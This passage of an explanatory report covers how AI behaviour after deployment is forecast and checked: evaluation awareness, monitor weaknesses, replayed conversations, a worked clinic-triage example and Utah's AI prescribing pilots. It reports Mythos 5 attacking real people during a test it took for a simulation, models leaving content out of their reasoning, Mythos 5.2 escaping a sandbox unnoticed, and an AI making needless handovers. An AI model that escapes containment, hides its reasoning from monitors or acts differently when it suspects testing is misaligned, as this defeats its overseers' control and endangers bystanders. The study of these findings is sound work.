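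Evaluation awareness matters less if a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that awareness and its effect on behaviour need separate measurements. Anthropic reported that awareness seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

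The bias can go either way. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often wrongly reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. A model may therefore behave worse when it believes, perhaps wrongly, that it is in a test.

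AISI's December findings also affect the judges in Deployment Simulation, which read a model's written reasoning to detect deception. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, includes these results:

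- Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.
- Newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still found this hard over tens of thousands of words.
- When AISI told models to escape from its weakest simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. The monitor saw only the models' actions.

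Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of the sandbox runs and escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and the models were following instructions, so these figures measure what the models can do, not how often they do it in use. If models start to leave any mention of deception out of their reasoning without being told to, judges could miss the deception in both replays and real conversations.

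### Replaying work that involves tools

Replaying is harder when the model acts as an agent. If the retailer replays March's refund requests with a new assistant, the assistant must not pay the refunds again. The retailer also can't just reuse the old results from its order database, because the new assistant may look up something different.

OpenAI simulated tool responses in a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A second model, GPT-5.4, generated the responses. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. Another GPT-5.4 model compared real sessions with simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected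 from guessing.

Rates of misbehavior were also similar in real GPT-5.4 sessions and in replays with GPT-5.4. This suggests the simulator is realistic, but forecasting a new model's behavior is a harder test. The team forecast GPT-5.5's behavior from the same sessions, but the paper doesn't compare that forecast with what happened later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company was still using the method for its internal coding work in September.

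### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat or check these forecasts because they can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains about a million chats from people who used ChatGPT models for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies to about 100,000 of these chats, then compared the rates of 19 behaviors in those replies with the rates in real use.

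The forecasts were rough but informative. For the three models in the main study, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. Some errors were much larger, with 95% of Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts falling between about 11 times too low and 11 times too high. Six behaviors connected with agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, had errors about 37 times as large as the others. WildChat contains few conversations involving such work.

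WildChat predicted the order of the models less well. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models separately for each behavior, and the WildChat and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. A forecast can be within a factor of two or three of the real rate and still rank two similar models in the wrong order.

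Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the judge couldn't see it in the main study, the average error on deceptive and similar behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, asking GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll leave open whether ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behavior or Petri's overall scores largely reflect ordinary faults. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. No rates from real use exist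 for the other companies' models, so the comparison doesn't show that either method predicts behavior in the field.

A company with its own message archive doesn't need WildChat. Before the retailer accepts June's model, it can replay a few thousand of March's messages and have staff mark a sample of the replies. That is enough to notice if the share of wrong answers has risen from 5% to 8%, but far too few to measure a behavior that occurs ten times in 100,000 replies.

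### Ranking agents by how well their order carries over

Deployment Simulation mainly addresses how much a system misbehaves. To compare systems, Patel proposes that leaderboards rank agents by predictive validity, here meaning only how well their positions carry over to unseen cases. The proposal concerns AssetOpsBench, which tests agents on maintaining industrial equipment, and includes three checks. The mildest holds back a random part of the benchmark. The next ranks agents on all but one type of equipment, then tests them on the remaining type. The hardest rewords the requests, renames the machines and adds irrelevant details.

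A correlation between two rankings describes a whole leaderboard, so it can't say which agent should come first. Patel therefore suggests a separate score for each agent:

α × (average score) − β × (how much its rank varies between checks) − γ × (how much its score varies between cases)

The weights α, β and γ are still undecided. They matter a great deal, because an agent that alternates between first and fifth place is penalised for changes in rank, while one that reliably comes tenth is not.

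The main evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams, which compared a public ranking with one on hidden cases. For the 20 teams in the planning track that could be compared, the correlation was 0.69. Their scores fell by an average of 11.3 points on the hidden cases, so the teams' order carried over better than their scores. However, these teams had only eight different public scores, and so many ties make any ranking unstable. For 13 teams in the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, but the 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

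Patel specified results that would refute the proposal, including a correlation of 0.85 or higher on most of the checks, but has not yet run the experiment. Patel also has no data on real outcomes, such as how often operators override an agent or whether equipment fails less often. The proposal is a reasonable way for leaderboards to find rankings that don't hold on new cases, but passing all three checks shows only that a ranking holds on other tests.

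## Reaching a deployment decision: a worked example

Suppose a clinic network is considering an AI assistant that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and advises them to stay at home, book an appointment or go to an emergency department. All figures in this example are invented. The vendor tested the assistant on 1,000 cases (700 routine, 250 moderate and 50 urgent), and an LLM judge marked whether the advice had the right level of urgency. The headline score is 88.9%.

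Physicians check a sample of the judge's marks and find a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The clinic can then correct each raw score with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which here means subtracting 0.20 and dividing by 0.75:

| | Routine | Moderate | Urgent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 700 | 250 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Judge passes | 92% | 84% | 70% | 88.9% |
| Corrected accuracy | 96% | 85.3% | 66.7% | 91.9% |
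| Share of the clinic's patients | 50% | 35% | 15% | |
| Corrected accuracy, clinic's mix | | | | 87.9% |

This judge understates accuracies above 80% and overstates those below, so correction raises the overall score but lowers the score on urgent cases. The clinic also sees three times as many urgent cases as the test contained, and reweighting to the clinic's mix lowers the overall score to 87.9%. That is only one point from the vendor's headline score, so a buyer who looked only at the overall score might think the corrections were pointless.

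### What each failure costs

The clinic values correct advice at 1 unit compared with what it does now. It puts the cost of a failure at 1 unit for a routine case (an unnecessary appointment), 5 for a moderate one and 20 for an urgent one. The highest acceptable failure rate is the benefit divided by the benefit plus the cost, which gives limits of 50%, 16.7% and 4.8%. For every 1,000 of the clinic's patients, the results would be:

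| | Patients | Failure rate (95% interval) | Limit | Failures | Cost of failures | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 500 | 4.0% (1.3% to 6.7%) | 50% | 20 | 20 | +460 |
| Moderate | 350 | 14.7% (8.6% to 20.7%) | 16.7% | 51 | 257 | +42 |
| Urgent | 150 | 33.3% (16.4% to 50.3%) | 4.8% | 50 | 1,000 | −900 |
| All | 1,000 | 12.1% | | 121 | 1,277 | −398 |

The system's failure rate on routine cases is well below the limit. Its failure rate on urgent cases is too high, since even the lower end of the interval is more than three times the limit. On moderate cases, the estimated failure rate is within the limit, but sampling error alone means the true rate could be near 21%. Urgent cases are 15% of the patients and account for 78% of the harm from failures.

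The overall score doesn't show any of this, and averaging the costs doesn't help. The average cost of a failure, weighted by the clinic's mix of patients, is 5.25 units, which gives an overall limit of 16%. The assistant's 12.1% failure rate is below that limit, yet using it loses the clinic about 0.4 units per patient. The average is misleading because it would be right only if failures were equally likely in every group, and they are most common in the groups where they cost the most.

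Switching to the vendor's mix of cases changes the score by only one point, but with the same accuracies and costs, it turns a loss of 398 units per 1,000 patients into a gain of 374.

The overall score can also rank two assistants in the wrong order. A hypothetical rival with corrected accuracies of 90%, 84% and 92% would score 88.6% on the vendor's mix, three points below the first assistant, but would give the clinic a gain of 312 units. It would still not meet the limit for urgent cases.

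### What the calculation leaves out

The intervals in the table treat the judge's error rates as known. If those rates were estimated from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the interval for moderate cases would widen to between 7% and 23%. Even if the rates were known exactly, the clinic would need about 2,300 moderate cases to bring the upper limit below 16.7%, assuming the estimate stayed the same. More cases alone wouldn't achieve this if the rates came from those 200 answers, because a margin of about five points would remain however many cases the judge marked.

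The clinic also assumed that the judge makes the same errors on all three kinds of case. This hardly affects the decision for urgent cases, because the assistant would meet the limit only if the judge were wrongly failing more than a quarter of its correct answers. There are only 50 urgent cases, so physicians could mark them all. But the test was too small to approve urgent use whatever the result, because by the 3/*n* rule the failure rate could still be as high as 6% even if all 50 answers were correct.

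The vendor ran each case only once, so the clinic can't tell whether the assistant's failures on moderate cases are consistent enough for staff to take over those cases.

No patients took part in the test either. If just 2.4% of patients with moderate conditions misunderstood or ignored correct advice, the failure rate for that group would exceed its limit. The loss in the Oxford experiment was far larger, at least 12 percentage points.

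Finally, the clinic set the failure costs using its own judgment. Moderate cases pass only if a failure costs less than about 5.8 units, so choosing 6 instead of 5 would reverse the decision. For urgent cases, 20 units is probably too low for a mistake that can kill someone, and a higher cost would only lower the limit further.

### Restricting the use

The clinic has good evidence for routine cases, so it might use the assistant only for those. But the assistant's job is to find out which patients are routine, so the clinic would need another way to screen patients first, such as a nurse or a fixed list of warning signs like chest pain.

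Routine use gains 460 units per 1,000 patients, but urgent cases that the screening misses reduce that gain. If the missed cases are ordinary urgent cases, each loses an average of 6 units, and missing 77 of the 150 would cancel the gain. But the missed cases are likely to be the deceptive ones. If the assistant fails on all of them, missing 23 is enough to cancel the gain, so the screening has to catch about 85% of urgent cases to break even.

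Having a physician approve the advice before a patient sees it is another kind of restriction. If the physician corrects a share *d* of the assistant's failures, the review is worth

failure rate × *d* × (benefit + cost of a failure)

per case. With *d* at 80%, that is 0.06 units for a routine case, 0.70 for a moderate one and 5.6 for an urgent one. Approval is therefore probably worth paying for on moderate cases and not on routine ones. On urgent cases it is worth the most but still isn't enough, because 6.7% of the advice would remain wrong. The clinic should keep those cases with its staff.

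### Testing with people

A field test is the natural next step for moderate cases. NIST (2025) describes one approach, the pilot of its ARIA program (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which had three levels of testing. In model testing, the system receives a fixed set of prompts; in red teaming, people try to make it break its rules; and in field testing, people use it for a realistic task. The tasks were finding out about a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. Annotators then labeled 508 conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires.

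NIST combined the results into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testing, annotators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.06 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.56 |

Each row is a different application doing a different task, so NIST warns against comparing scores between them. Applications A and B looked safer with the fixed prompts than in the field test, and C looked riskier. A developer therefore couldn't have corrected the model-testing scores by adding the same amount to each to account for real users. Only the human tests included users' opinions, so the fourth column leaves them out. This doesn't change the direction of any of the three differences.

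The model tests used only three to eight prompts per task. The barbecue in the meal prompts had to be vegetarian, then under $50, then free of nuts, then safe for someone with celiac disease, which may have been harder than anything the field testers asked for. The testers also followed instructions to imagine a need, so the pilot was closer to the Oxford experiment than to actual use. ARIA shows how to run such a test but sets no passing score. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification program.

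NIST asked testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip. The clinic could adapt this question by asking people whether they would follow the advice they received, which the vendor's test doesn't measure.

The clinic could then run the assistant silently alongside its nurses, with patients receiving only the nurses' advice. This would test the assistant on real descriptions of symptoms and the real mix of cases without putting anyone at risk. It wouldn't show how patients respond to the assistant, so the clinic needs both tests.

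### Loosening oversight in stages

A company can also start with full supervision and reduce it as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose app is allowed to issue first prescriptions for acne. The pilot, which the state authorized in October 2026, runs until October 5, 2027.

The pilot starts with a narrow use. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app treats only adults, offers only topical treatments such as creams, excludes severe acne, and selects from preapproved treatment plans. Most of these limits are easy to enforce, unlike the clinic's limit to routine cases. Checking a patient's age or whether a treatment is on the permitted list doesn't require the AI's judgment, although assessing the severity of someone's acne might.

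A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The app then issues prescriptions itself up to the 500th patient, and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In the last stage, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes this sample as weekly. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement, reports that it is 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. It also reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. To move on, the app needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

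### What 100 clean cases can show

Suppose the physicians approve all of the first 100 prescriptions without a change. By the 3/*n* rule, they would probably reject fewer than 3% of prescriptions overall. That is good enough if a bad prescription does at most about 32 times as much harm as a good one does good, which seems a reasonable assumption for a cream that might irritate the skin.

An absence of observed harm is very weak evidence about the risk of serious harm. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, the chance of seeing none would be 90% in the first 100 patients and 61% in the first 500. Physicians also stop bad prescriptions during the first stage, so an absence of harm in that stage reflects the safety of the app and its physicians together. The app first runs without that protection in the second stage. At a 3% error rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a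 prescription that a physician would have rejected.

A physician who finds a mistake with an acne cream a few days later can usually still stop the treatment, but in an emergency that would be too late. Reviewing decisions afterwards is therefore suitable when the harm is slow and reversible, and the clinic couldn't use this stage for urgent cases even if the assistant were much better at them.

The 100 cases also have to include enough urgent ones. Only about 15 of the clinic's first 100 patients would be urgent, and even if the assistant got all 15 right, its failure rate on urgent cases could still be as high as 18%. Showing that the rate is below 4.8% would take at least 63 urgent cases, all answered correctly, and the clinic would need to see around 420 patients to get that many.

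The 95% requirement is also an imprecise test. With one prescription per patient, an app with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail about 38% of the time. Physicians may agree too readily if they see the app's choice before making their own.

### Results from Utah's earlier pilot

Utah began a similar pilot with the company Doctronic in January 2026, for renewing existing prescriptions. In its proposal, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time (in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

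Agreement was lower in the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information first in the other 9%. The two figures come from different tasks, and asking for a lab result doesn't mean the physician found an error. But a regulator who had taken the 99.2% as a forecast would have expected disagreement in fewer than one case in 100, rather than the nine in 100 seen in the pilot.

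A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals, and at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all recommended renewals. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician had approved. Under a 95% requirement like the one for the acne app, the pilot would fail at 91% and pass at 97%, so the rule has to specify in advance which figure to use.

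Agreement also covers only the cases that the AI handled. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing the Utah broadcaster KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. A patient needs to know how often the service completes a request, as well as how often physicians agree with it. The AI may also be too cautious, since physicians considered 31% of the cases it handed over to be unnecessary handovers, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

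The agreement requires physicians to approve renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and to review the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI may renew 191 drugs, from allergy tablets to blood thinners, so 250 patients averages little more than one per drug. Nonalgorithmic describes the 250 as applying to each group of medicines, which would be a much stronger check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a guide to AI systems for software work, applies the same principle to agents. An agent's authority should widen one step at a time within a single kind of action, and success at one kind is not evidence about another.

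Jarmak also shows why a small random sample is a poor way to watch for rare faults. If 2% of items are defective, a sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Reviewers can instead sample more of the risky cases. In Utah, they could check every renewal of a blood thinner and one in 20 renewals of an allergy tablet. They would then have to reweight the results to estimate the overall failure rate.

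The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that, about three months into the pilot, the state knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. Nobody can calculate an acceptable failure rate without an estimate of the benefit. The state may have been right to check safety first, but safety data alone can't justify a permanent program.

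### What a report should disclose

Utah requires Doctronic to report each month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. A buyer or regulator should ask for at least the following:

- The exact system and version, its intended users and cases, what counts as a failure, and the acceptable failure rates, with the date on which someone set them.
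- The number of cases and the accuracy for each group, with the deployment mix and where it came from.
- Raw and corrected scores, the judge's error rates for each group, the size of the calibration set, and the number of attempts that never reached the grader.
- How many times the system attempted each case, and how often the result changed.
- The worst failures, described one by one.
- Who reviewed the system's decisions, how many they reviewed, and whether they saw the system's answer before giving their own.
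- How many people asked for help in actual use, how many of those requests the system completed, and what complaints and harm followed.
- The results that would allow less oversight, and those that would bring it back.
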